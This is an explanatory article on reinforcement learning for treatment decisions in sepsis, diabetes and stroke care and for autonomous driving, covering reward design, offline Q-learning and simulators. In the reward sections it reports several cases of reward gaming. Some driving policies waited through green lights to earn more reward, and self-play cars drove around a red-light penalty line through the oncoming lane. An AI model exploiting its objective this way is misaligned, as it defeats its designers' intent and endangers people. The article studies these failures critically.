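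Even a short list of actions can include some with little evidence behind them. Rhee defined only six drug strategies for stroke, and doctors chose the most common one for 58.9% of patients and the least common for 1.7%.

### Timing: grouping records into fixed intervals

Clinicians make decisions at irregular times. They may act within minutes when a patient deteriorates, then leave the treatment unchanged for hours. The standard Markov decision process does not represent the varying time between decisions, so researchers usually average the records into equal intervals (binning, or temporal resampling). Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed used resampled data, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times. They then tested how binning affects real records and policies trained on simulated records.

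The real records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and covered 12,238 intensive care patients receiving continuous insulin. The researchers looked for cases where a clinician had responded to a glucose reading. They found 39,342 readings above 10 mmol/L followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 readings below 3.9 mmol/L followed by a decrease, with a median delay of 8 minutes. They then grouped the data into intervals of one to four hours.

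Suppose a patient's glucose spikes at 1:10 pm, a nurse raises the insulin at 1:24, and the records are grouped into four-hour intervals starting at noon. To keep the policy from seeing readings taken after a decision, researchers pair the insulin given between noon and 4 pm with the average glucose from 8 am to noon. The spike then comes after the insulin in the data, as if the extra insulin had caused it. Grouping the records reversed the order for over 70% of the glucose-insulin pairs, and wider intervals reversed more. A high figure is expected, because two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same four-hour interval about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate insulin changes into one.

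For the simulated trial, the team modified the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator so that decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. A policy trained online stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated 10 million steps of data. The researchers prepared four versions of these data: one unprocessed, one with a decision recorded every 10 minutes, one in 2-hour bins and one in 4-hour bins. They trained a behaviour-cloning policy and two offline Q-learning policies on each version, repeating every run with 50 random seeds. They then tested the policies on six simulated patients excluded from training. The reward favoured glucose in the normal range and deducted 10,000 if glucose became dangerously high or low.

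The Q-learning policies trained on unprocessed data clearly beat the stand-in clinician. Every policy trained on 4-hour bins did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on unprocessed data. Recording a decision every 10 minutes reduced performance less, but it trained policies as if they could frequently change a dose that might run for two hours.

The researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's performance from the records alone. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on unprocessed data, but on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital with only binned records could therefore mistake a harmful policy for a good one and start a trial of it.

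The 60% figure may not apply to sepsis. The simulated clinician made a decision every 65 minutes on average, so each 4-hour bin merged nearly four decisions, and the loss might be smaller where clinicians adjust treatment less often. The time between decisions was also random, whereas real clinicians return sooner when a patient gets worse. The reversed order of events is more troubling, because it appeared in real records and sepsis researchers also usually use 4-hour intervals.

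Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural gaps and using a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time until the next decision, Δt, can vary. The Q-learning update becomes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ^Δt max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

R = p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + … + γ^(Δt−1) p_Δt

Here p₁, p₂, … are the rewards at each tick while the action continues. Suppose each tick lasts 10 minutes and earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the highest value estimate in the next state is 50. For a one-hour dose, R is 5.85 and the next state's estimate is multiplied by 0.99⁶, or about 0.941, which gives a target of 52.9. For a two-hour dose, R is 11.36 and the multiplier is about 0.886, which gives a target of 55.7. The ordinary update would multiply the estimate by 0.99 in both cases.

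*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) had already adapted three algorithms in this way and applied the approach to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The weakness of this approach is that the gaps in the records partly reflect how one hospital staffs its wards. If another hospital checks its patients half as often, the timing again differs from what the policy was trained on.

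Shortening the fixed interval is a simpler remedy. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays, adjusting the dose levels to match, and tested each policy on data with all four step lengths. Both training methods restricted the policy to doses that clinicians were reasonably likely to give. When Sun and Tang estimated those likelihoods once and kept them fixed, the 1-hour and 2-hour policies were the most stable and did best overall. When a neural network learned the likelihoods during training, however, 8-hour policies sometimes scored highest.

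The differences were small. On 1-hour data, the fixed-estimate policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3, against 94.1 for the clinicians, and their margins of error overlapped. The 4-hour policy's high score had an effective sample size of only about 26 patient records.

These scores also come from binned records, and evaluation on such records proved too optimistic in the insulin trial. Sun and Tang also kept γ at 0.99 per step regardless of step length. After 80 hours, survival keeps 45% of its value with 1-hour steps and 90% with 8-hour steps, so changing the step length also changed how much late survival counted. In an earlier sensitivity study, Lu and colleagues found that 1-hour steps altered the learned policy. Together, the two studies are a good reason to stop treating four hours as the default, but they don't establish which interval is best.

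Driving simulators use time steps of a fixed length, but that length still affects how heavily the discount factor γ reduces future rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, CIRL, that used steps of 0.1 seconds and a γ of 0.9, so the penalty for a crash three seconds ahead counts at only 4% of its value. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car is still 50 metres from the crash at that point, when early braking would help most. With a γ of 0.99, the penalty would count at 74%.

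### Reward: survival, organ failure or blood pressure

Unlike a game, medicine has no natural score. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for clinical use and argue that it should count as a research contribution in its own right.

Survival is the obvious reward, because it matters most to patients and a policy can't earn it just by improving a number on a monitor. However, a single reward at the end gives little information about which of 18 decisions helped. The reward also depends on when researchers measure survival. Sun and Tang measure it at discharge or at the end of the record, so the policy still receives the full +100 if a patient dies a week after going home.

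Many researchers therefore add a reward at every step for improvement in the SOFA score, which adds up the severity of failure in six organ systems and runs from 0 to 24. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers it to a purely final outcome because clinicians can interpret it and it suits a sequence of treatments. Researchers often combine it with lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), the main part of the reward at each step is:

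r = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh limits any change to the range from −1 to 1. The reward also deducts 0.025 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, and ends with +15 for survival or −15 for death. Suppose a patient's SOFA score worsens by 2 points while lactate falls by 1. The SOFA term gives −0.25 and the lactate term gives +1.52, so the step earns +1.27 even though the patient's organ function has declined. SOFA would have to rise by more than 12 points to cancel the lactate term.

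The squeezing also creates a loophole. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the penalty is 2.0. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the policy earns 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the policy has a net gain of 4.1, more than a quarter of the survival bonus. A policy may never learn to exploit this, but the designers can close the loophole before training by rewarding the change in lactate without squeezing it.

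Targets for vital signs give even faster feedback. *medDreamer* (2025) trains a policy to manage mechanical ventilation, rewarding it for keeping oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure within acceptable ranges and for patient survival. Clinicians already use such targets, so they can easily check whether the ranges are sensible. In sepsis, a blood-pressure target would be riskier, because the policy could reach it by giving more vasopressor even while the drug deprived other organs of blood.

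Survival should remain in the reward, with a weight large enough that the intermediate terms can't outweigh it. The weights also need testing, because small changes can alter the policy profoundly, as *medR* (2026) points out. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares rewards fairly by training the same algorithm with the same settings on a survival reward, a SOFA and lactate reward, one built on an early-warning score, and one learned from clinicians' notes.

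A reward based on outcomes can mislead even when the state includes severity. Rhee trained policies on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 to 6. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information that did not include the treatment and rewarded only the difference:

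r = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

After the same correction to the deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.291). Rhee concludes that the original reward had counted patients' initial severity as an effect of treatment. However, the correction may remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, and the new reward also drops separate terms for death and good recovery. In theory, subtracting a number fixed at the outset should lower the policy's and the doctors' scores equally and leave the gap unchanged. The gap shrank, so at least part of the original gain may have been an error in the evaluation, which would also be a reason to distrust it.

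### Reward: when crashing scores higher than staying parked

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on driving. Their simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven was the original reward for the CARLA simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts 2 for moving fully into another lane and 0.00002 for a crash that destroys the car. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour, drifts into the other lane and crashes halfway scores:

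500 + (0.05 × 60) − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car scores 0. Destroying the car costs as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Other rewards gave similar results:

| Task and reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
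| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

A completed trip always scores highest, so these rewards don't teach a car to crash on purpose. But the first four give it no reason to refuse a trip, however dangerous. The intersection reward passes the check, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk it tolerates. If p is the chance of crossing safely, going and waiting are equally good when:

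−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.83

The car would therefore score higher by going than by waiting, even if it crashed in almost one in six attempts. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game.

One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a car may learn to avoid them by staying still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier system whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, so staying still was often its best strategy. Bouton and colleagues' car did the same in dense traffic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. This is better than leaving it low, because the final policy is then trained with the penalty its designers think is right.

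Another common way to get a car moving, used in 13 of the 19 papers, is to reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. But that behaviour can be wrong in a particular case. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar failure with an older reward function that rewarded the car at every step for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the short green phase and collect more reward at the next red light.

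Their own reward pays only for progress along the route:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the trip and deducts T = 1. Since a route offers only 100 points, waiting at a green light earns nothing. The simple reward was harder to learn from when each update used a small batch of experience. The program then scored 21 on a driving benchmark, compared with 34 using the older reward. With larger batches, it scored 38 using the simple reward and 2 using the older one. With 300 million steps of training, it reached 64 using the simple reward.

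The new reward removes the loophole at traffic lights, but it would still fail the parked-car check, because a drive that crashes halfway scores about 50 − 1 = 49, while staying put scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that the car would not avoid driving early in training. That makes sense in a simulator, but their policy would need a much larger penalty, or a separate safety check, before it drove on a road.

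A similar comparison would reveal flaws in other recent rewards. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* deducts 10 for a collision, leaving the road or stopping dangerously. Penalizing dangerous stops discourages the car from sitting still, but because the penalty is the same as for a collision, a car about to hit someone gains nothing by making a dangerous stop instead. Delavari and colleagues list small bonuses for every step without a collision among the rewards used in CARLA studies, and a parked car can collect those too.

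Designers usually find such problems by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and training length, with unknown effects with others. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates much of this search for a racing game. A language model proposed rewards from written instructions, and a vision-language model and people judged the resulting driving. The system produced policies competitive with a champion-level program. But a judge who watches a few laps will rarely see a one-in-a-million failure, so the method offers little protection against rare crashes on a road.

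Inspecting the trained network may help to catch a bad reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared three rewards using the same network design and training data, and found that the reward influenced which parts of the scene the network gave weight to. Engineers could use these weights to check whether a policy takes account of pedestrians, for example, although the weights don't necessarily explain its decisions.

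Knox and colleagues also considered measuring everything in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with published estimates. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, deaths would cost about 13 cents a mile. If a robotaxi earned $2 a mile and deaths were the only cost, running it would still earn a positive reward at 15 times that death rate. Monetary values can be used to weigh a smoother ride against a faster one, but the risk of death needs its own limit, like Koopman's minimum requirements.

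## Learning from records and simulators instead of on people

Once developers have defined the task, they can train the policy offline on records or online in a simulator. Records describe real people, but they show only the results of actions somebody took, so the policy may overestimate how well other actions would work. The policy can try any action in a simulator, but it may learn behavior that works only because the simulator is inaccurate.

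### How Q-learning overrates untried treatments

Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Suppose a network has estimated the value of five fluid doses for one kind of patient, using the AI Clinician's rewards:

| Fluid level | Times clinicians gave it | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 51 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
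| 3 | 200 | 58 | 57 |
| 4 | 12 | 45 | 49 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 75 |

The estimates are accurate where there are plenty of records. There are none for level 5, so the network extrapolates from other doses and patients and gets 75. The maximum selects this inflated estimate, so the target for the previous dose becomes 0.99 × 75 = 74.25 when it should be 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. That error in turn raises the target for the dose before it. If each step always led to the next, the first of 18 doses would still be overvalued by about 12.6 points.

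This happens even if the network's estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose 20 untried dose pairs are all worth 40, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The chance that all 20 are too low is about one in a million, so the highest estimate is almost always 50.

Offline learning cannot correct these overestimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the problem extrapolation error and demonstrate it with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one had chosen the actions that generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial. Training on a million steps from an expert didn't help either. The learner soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

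Medical researchers were slow to respond to this problem. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, found that studies of treatment had relied almost exclusively on ordinary reinforcement learning methods, especially double deep Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value. This reduces overestimation but does not identify which doses are missing from the records.

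### Three ways to stay close to the records

Batch-constrained learning removes unfamiliar actions before taking the maximum. In BCQ, the version by Fujimoto and colleagues, one network generates actions that resemble the recorded ones, a second adjusts them slightly, and a Q-network picks the best. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to discrete actions such as dose levels. The adapted method excludes any action whose estimated probability is below a chosen fraction of the most common action's. With a cut-off of 30%, only levels 2 and 3 in the table would remain, and the policy would correctly choose level 2.

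Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a table-based version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, if an action in a given state always has the same result. Patients are not that predictable, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The cut-off can also exclude a rare treatment that works.

Conservative Q-learning keeps every action available but penalises high estimates that the records don't support. For each recorded state s and action a, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise:

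α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ ( Q(s, a) − target )²

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the ordinary Q-learning error. The logarithm in the first term is always close to the highest estimate, which is 75 in the table, so for a patient who received level 2 the bracket is about 75 − 60 = 15. Training can shrink the bracket by lowering the estimate for level 5, and no record of level 5 raises that estimate again. Once the estimate is well below 60, the bracket for level 2 is only about 0.05 and the penalty has almost no further effect.

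Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy in each recorded state is very unlikely to exceed its true value, although the estimate for an individual action can still be too high. With more data, a smaller α is enough. On many simulated tasks, their method scored two to five times as high as earlier methods.

The proof assumes that the records are enough to work out what each action does, which is often false in medicine. For example, the previous section's hypothetical drug helped every patient but went mostly to the severely ill. The records contained 1,000 patients with the drug and 1,000 without it, so both choices were well represented. If the state left out severity, conservative Q-learning would still learn to withhold the drug.

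The penalty can also make a policy copy common but mediocre practice. Nambiar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on diabetes and sepsis records, and found that it agreed with clinical practice more than double deep Q-learning did and had better estimated outcomes. To reduce its bias towards common treatments, they resampled the records so that rare treatments appeared more often, which improved the estimated outcomes further. But resampling adds no new patients, so it also magnifies the influence of chance results in the rare cases. In Rhee's stroke data, where doctors chose the rarest of six strategies 1.7% of the time, equalising the six would mean using each of those records about ten times.

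Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead reduce the excess pessimism by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy. They prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, and their method beat single-step methods on standard simulated benchmarks.

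Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action during training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it has three parts. The first learns a value V(s) for each state from the recorded actions alone, using a lopsided squared error:

τ (Q − V)² if Q is above V, and (1 − τ)(Q − V)² if Q is below V

Suppose clinicians gave two doses equally often in some state, and the doses have Q estimates of 40 and 60. With τ = 0.5, V is the average, 50. With τ = 0.7 it is 54, and with τ = 0.9 it is 58. As τ increases toward 1, V approaches the higher of the two estimates, and doses that nobody gave don't affect it.

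The second part trains Q towards r + γV(s′), without taking the maximum over all next actions. The third trains the policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With τ = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the better dose gets a weight of 1.82 and the worse one 0.25, so the policy copies the better dose about seven times as strongly.

The method is simple to describe, but its performance is sensitive to details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes, including using a different learning rate and leaving rewards unscaled, that each lowered the method's total score by 14% to 17% when made alone.

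### Conservative Q-learning for steroids in sepsis

Doctors disagree about whether steroids help in sepsis, because trials have had mixed results. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to the records of 3,070 patients from the MIMIC-IV database, then tested the finished policy on the records of 372 patients from eICU, a database that covers many American hospitals. The policy chose one steroid dose a day for up to seven days, based on 17 measurements. The final reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. One version of the reward also gave up to 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar.

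The policy recommended steroids less often than doctors gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 55% of the MIMIC-IV patients, while doctors gave them to 63%. For the eICU patients, the figures were 22% and 47%. The policy's estimated return was also higher than the doctors', at 1.94 versus 1.84 in MIMIC-IV and 1.82 versus 1.71 in eICU.

Those returns are too high for the stated reward. In MIMIC-IV, 38.6% of patients died, so the doctors' average final reward was 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.228. Even if every patient had earned the maximum intermediate reward on all seven days, their average return would be only about 1.28. The estimate of 1.84 for the doctors must therefore be wrong or on a different scale, and the policy's advantage of 0.10 comes from the same calculation.

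Another weakness is that Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone with no record of steroid treatment, so the policy never learned from patients whom doctors never gave steroids. The data are therefore poor evidence for a policy that mainly recommends using fewer steroids. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses and say that conservative Q-learning can't remove the bias in how doctors select patients for treatment.

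### Learning which treatments to avoid

Patient records may contain enough evidence to identify a dangerous treatment even when they don't contain enough to identify the best one. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. The method aims to warn doctors about treatments likely to lead to such a state.

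The method trains two Q-networks without discounting. One receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the other receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. If the first network's values, Q_D, were exact, −Q_D(s, a) would be the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care afterwards. A safe policy should then obey this rule:

probability of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

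If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with perfect later care, its Q_D is −0.8 or lower, and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a Q_D of −1. The second network provides a check, because the chance of recovery it estimates should also be low in a dead-end.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on MIMIC-III records of 17,730 sepsis patients who survived and 1,881 who died, with the usual 25 dose pairs as the treatment options. At the stricter of two warning levels, the networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

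Even these low error rates matter because far more patients survive than die. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 48-hour rates applied to all of them, the system would flag about eight patients who later died and five who lived. A doctor who denied treatment to everyone flagged would therefore abandon people who could recover, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags this way.

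Some dead-ends may also reflect decisions to stop treatment. The study counted a patient's last record as death, even when staff had withdrawn life support or the patient had asked to stop. If doctors always stop treatment in a certain state, every recorded path from it ends in death, whether or not more treatment could have helped. The AI Clinician's designers tried to avoid this problem by removing patients whose treatment had been stopped.

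The networks used double deep Q-learning, so they could also overestimate the chance of survival and miss real dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues suggest replacing this method with a newer offline one. They did not test the system at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its warnings.

*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) extends the approach to antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its system predicts each drug's risk of eight outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and advises against drugs whose predicted risk is too high. Given one patient who needed dialysis and one who did not, the system ranked the first as higher risk 92.3% of the time. The figures were 85.2% for death in intensive care and 84.3% for septic shock. These figures measure how well the system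 identifies patients at risk, but they don't show that a different drug would have kept those patients safe.

### Simulated patients

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests. Its equations describe how sugar passes from a meal into the blood, how the liver releases sugar and tissues use it, and how injected insulin takes effect. Each virtual adult, adolescent or child has different settings for those equations. A program can give a virtual patient too much insulin, observe the dangerous fall in blood sugar and start again.

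Such a simulator is possible because the main process involves a few substances that researchers can measure repeatedly, and because glucose responds to insulin within hours. Sepsis is much harder to model because it can start from many infections and affects the immune system, circulation and several organs at once. Two patients with similar charts may have different underlying problems, and no set of equations reliably predicts how either would respond to a litre of fluid.

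Researchers can instead train a network to simulate patients. *medDreamer* learns from hospital records to predict a patient's next condition and the reward after each treatment. The policy trains first on real histories that the model extends by a few simulated steps, then on fully simulated ones, so it can try treatments without endangering anyone. In tests on sepsis and mechanical ventilation, the policy reduced estimated mortality by 11.19% and 5.83%, respectively, compared with clinicians.

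However, the imagined patients come from the same records, so they inherit any confounding in them. The UVA/Padova simulator has an advantage here because its equations draw on experiments that measured how the body handles sugar and insulin.

### Why imitating drivers is not enough

Driving has far more records of competent behaviour than medicine, so a natural start is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy them. But the records cover only situations that human drivers got into. If the cloned policy steers slightly too far right, it reaches a position that few humans occupied, where its next decision is more likely to be wrong and take it further from the data. Researchers call this mismatch between the training situations and those the policy reaches covariate shift, a form of distribution shift.

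Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each one. Over ten seconds, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions if it recovered at once from every error, but about 5 if it never recovered from the first. Over 20 seconds, the first average doubles to 0.2 and the second nearly quadruples to about 19. Real policies fall between these extremes.

Practising in a simulator lets the policy experience its own mistakes and learn to recover. A reward adds something else that copying lacks, because it identifies a collision as worse than a small deviation from the human path. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested both ideas at Waymo and Google with over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their combined method maximises:

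expected return + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded human actions)

The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another road user or the road's edge. The imitation term, with weight λ, taught it everything else about normal driving. The researchers compared four methods, all trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure was any collision or departure from the road during a ten-second scene:

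| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with human, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than imitation with practice and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, however, it did no better than imitation with practice and covered less distance. Some of its safety may therefore have come from driving more slowly, although adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without greatly increasing failures. Reinforcement learning alone swerved and braked abruptly, which suggests that the simple reward was not enough without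 human examples.

The other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined method that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed road user hit the car after the car had left the recorded path. A real driver might have braked, so the test probably overstates how often the combined method would crash. It also can't show how well the car negotiates with people.

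### Self-play on simulated roads

Self-play solves the problem of unresponsive traffic by using copies of the same policy network to drive all the cars. The network learns from every car's experience. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that this creates an automatic curriculum, since the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published demonstration of simulator training for driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million kilometres. The network has only six million parameters and is trained without human driving data.

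The researchers gave each car different reward weights so that the cars would not learn to deal only with identical drivers. Some were cautious, others would run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each car had access to its own weights but not to those of the others, so it had to allow for unpredictable behaviour around it. The researchers also discarded up to 80% of the training experience, mostly uneventful driving from which the network had little left to learn.

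The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenes based on recorded Waymo drives, it had 187 collisions. The researchers judged that only five of these were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long test inside Gigaflow, it averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

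That comparison doesn't show that the policy is safer than people. In the long test, copies of the policy drove every vehicle, with settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few or no onboard sensors could supply such information, and generates simplified camera-like views for self-play instead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and largely left out perception.

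In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later tried the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Their best network scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The gap may reflect limits of self-play, but it does not refute the original result, because they also changed the map and the network design and used far less experience, between 57 and 630 simulated years.

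Some of the faults came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalised cars for crossing the line. Some cars learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive round the line and continue through the junction.

Other faults involved customs that the cars had no reason to learn. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction where the one on the side road should have given way. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the line marking who should yield, the cars' behaviour changed in only one test. Two copies of a policy can avoid each other under any convention they share, but a human on the main road expects the side-road car to wait. The cars also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at crossings.

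Human data can supply these customs. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for behaving as a model of human drivers would, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded driving. Using both seems sensible, because self-play provides practice in situations that are rare on the road.

### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

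Waymo trains its commercial system both in simulation and on records from its own cars. It adapts one large model, which it calls a foundation model, into a driver that proposes what the car should do, a simulator that generates the scene and the reactions of other road users, and a critic that evaluates the driving. These large versions are too slow to run in the car or in large-scale simulation, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce their behaviour.

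Reinforcement learning takes place in what Waymo calls the inner loop, where the driver acts in the simulator, receives rewards or penalties and adjusts. In an outer loop, the critic searches the fleet's logs from real roads for poor driving. Waymo generates better responses to those events, adds them to the training data and tests the new driver in simulation before releasing it. The outer loop lets the company find situations that its simulator had missed.

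Using one foundation model for all three parts also risks repeating the same error in each. If the model misidentifies an unusual barrier, for example, the simulator may draw it wrongly, the driver may ignore it and the critic may not flag the mistake. Real logs help only if a person or another system detects the error. This makes the separate onboard check especially important, provided it isn't subject to the same error.

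In 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a vast collection of videos. The World Model produces camera images and matching readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles or turn dashcam footage into a simulated drive. They can also create events that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

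Waymo says in its announcement that the simulations prepare its driver for rare events, but doesn't say whether it uses this model for reinforcement learning. The rarest scenes are also the hardest to verify, because engineers can compare a simulated left turn with thousands of real ones but have no fleet data on tornadoes. A convincing video may still get the movement of debris or the grip of the tyres wrong.

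### What driving can practise and medicine has to infer

The dead-end study's 19,611 patients, with at most 18 four-hour steps each, provide no more than about 353,000 treatment decisions. One Gigaflow run produces over a trillion steps, nearly three million times as many. More importantly, the Gigaflow policy learns from the results of its own actions, while the sepsis policy learns only from the results of the doctors' choices.

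The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that simulators are popular in driving and robotics partly because offline methods are weak, since developers would have less need to build simulators if they could learn reliably from records. Sepsis researchers do not yet have such simulators, but diabetes is closer to driving in this respect. Whether a simulator is available therefore depends as much on how well researchers understand the process as on the field.

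Engineers can test many of a driving simulator's predictions directly. They can brake hard on a closed track and compare the stopping distance with the prediction, or send a car with a safety driver through a difficult junction. They still have to infer some things from records, especially how people react to a car with nobody at the wheel. Doctors can't give a patient a dose they believe to be harmful just to test a model. Outside a trial, they can check its predictions only for treatments they were already willing to give, so the model remains untested on the unfamiliar treatments for which a policy would rely on it most.

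## Limiting the harm a policy can do while it learns and acts

Training on records keeps a policy close to treatments that people have tried, and training in a simulator lets it make its early mistakes in software. Neither sets a limit on the harm the policy may do once it acts on real people. Developers can write such a limit into the training objective or have a separate program check every action before it takes effect, and many systems do both.

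### Giving harm its own limit

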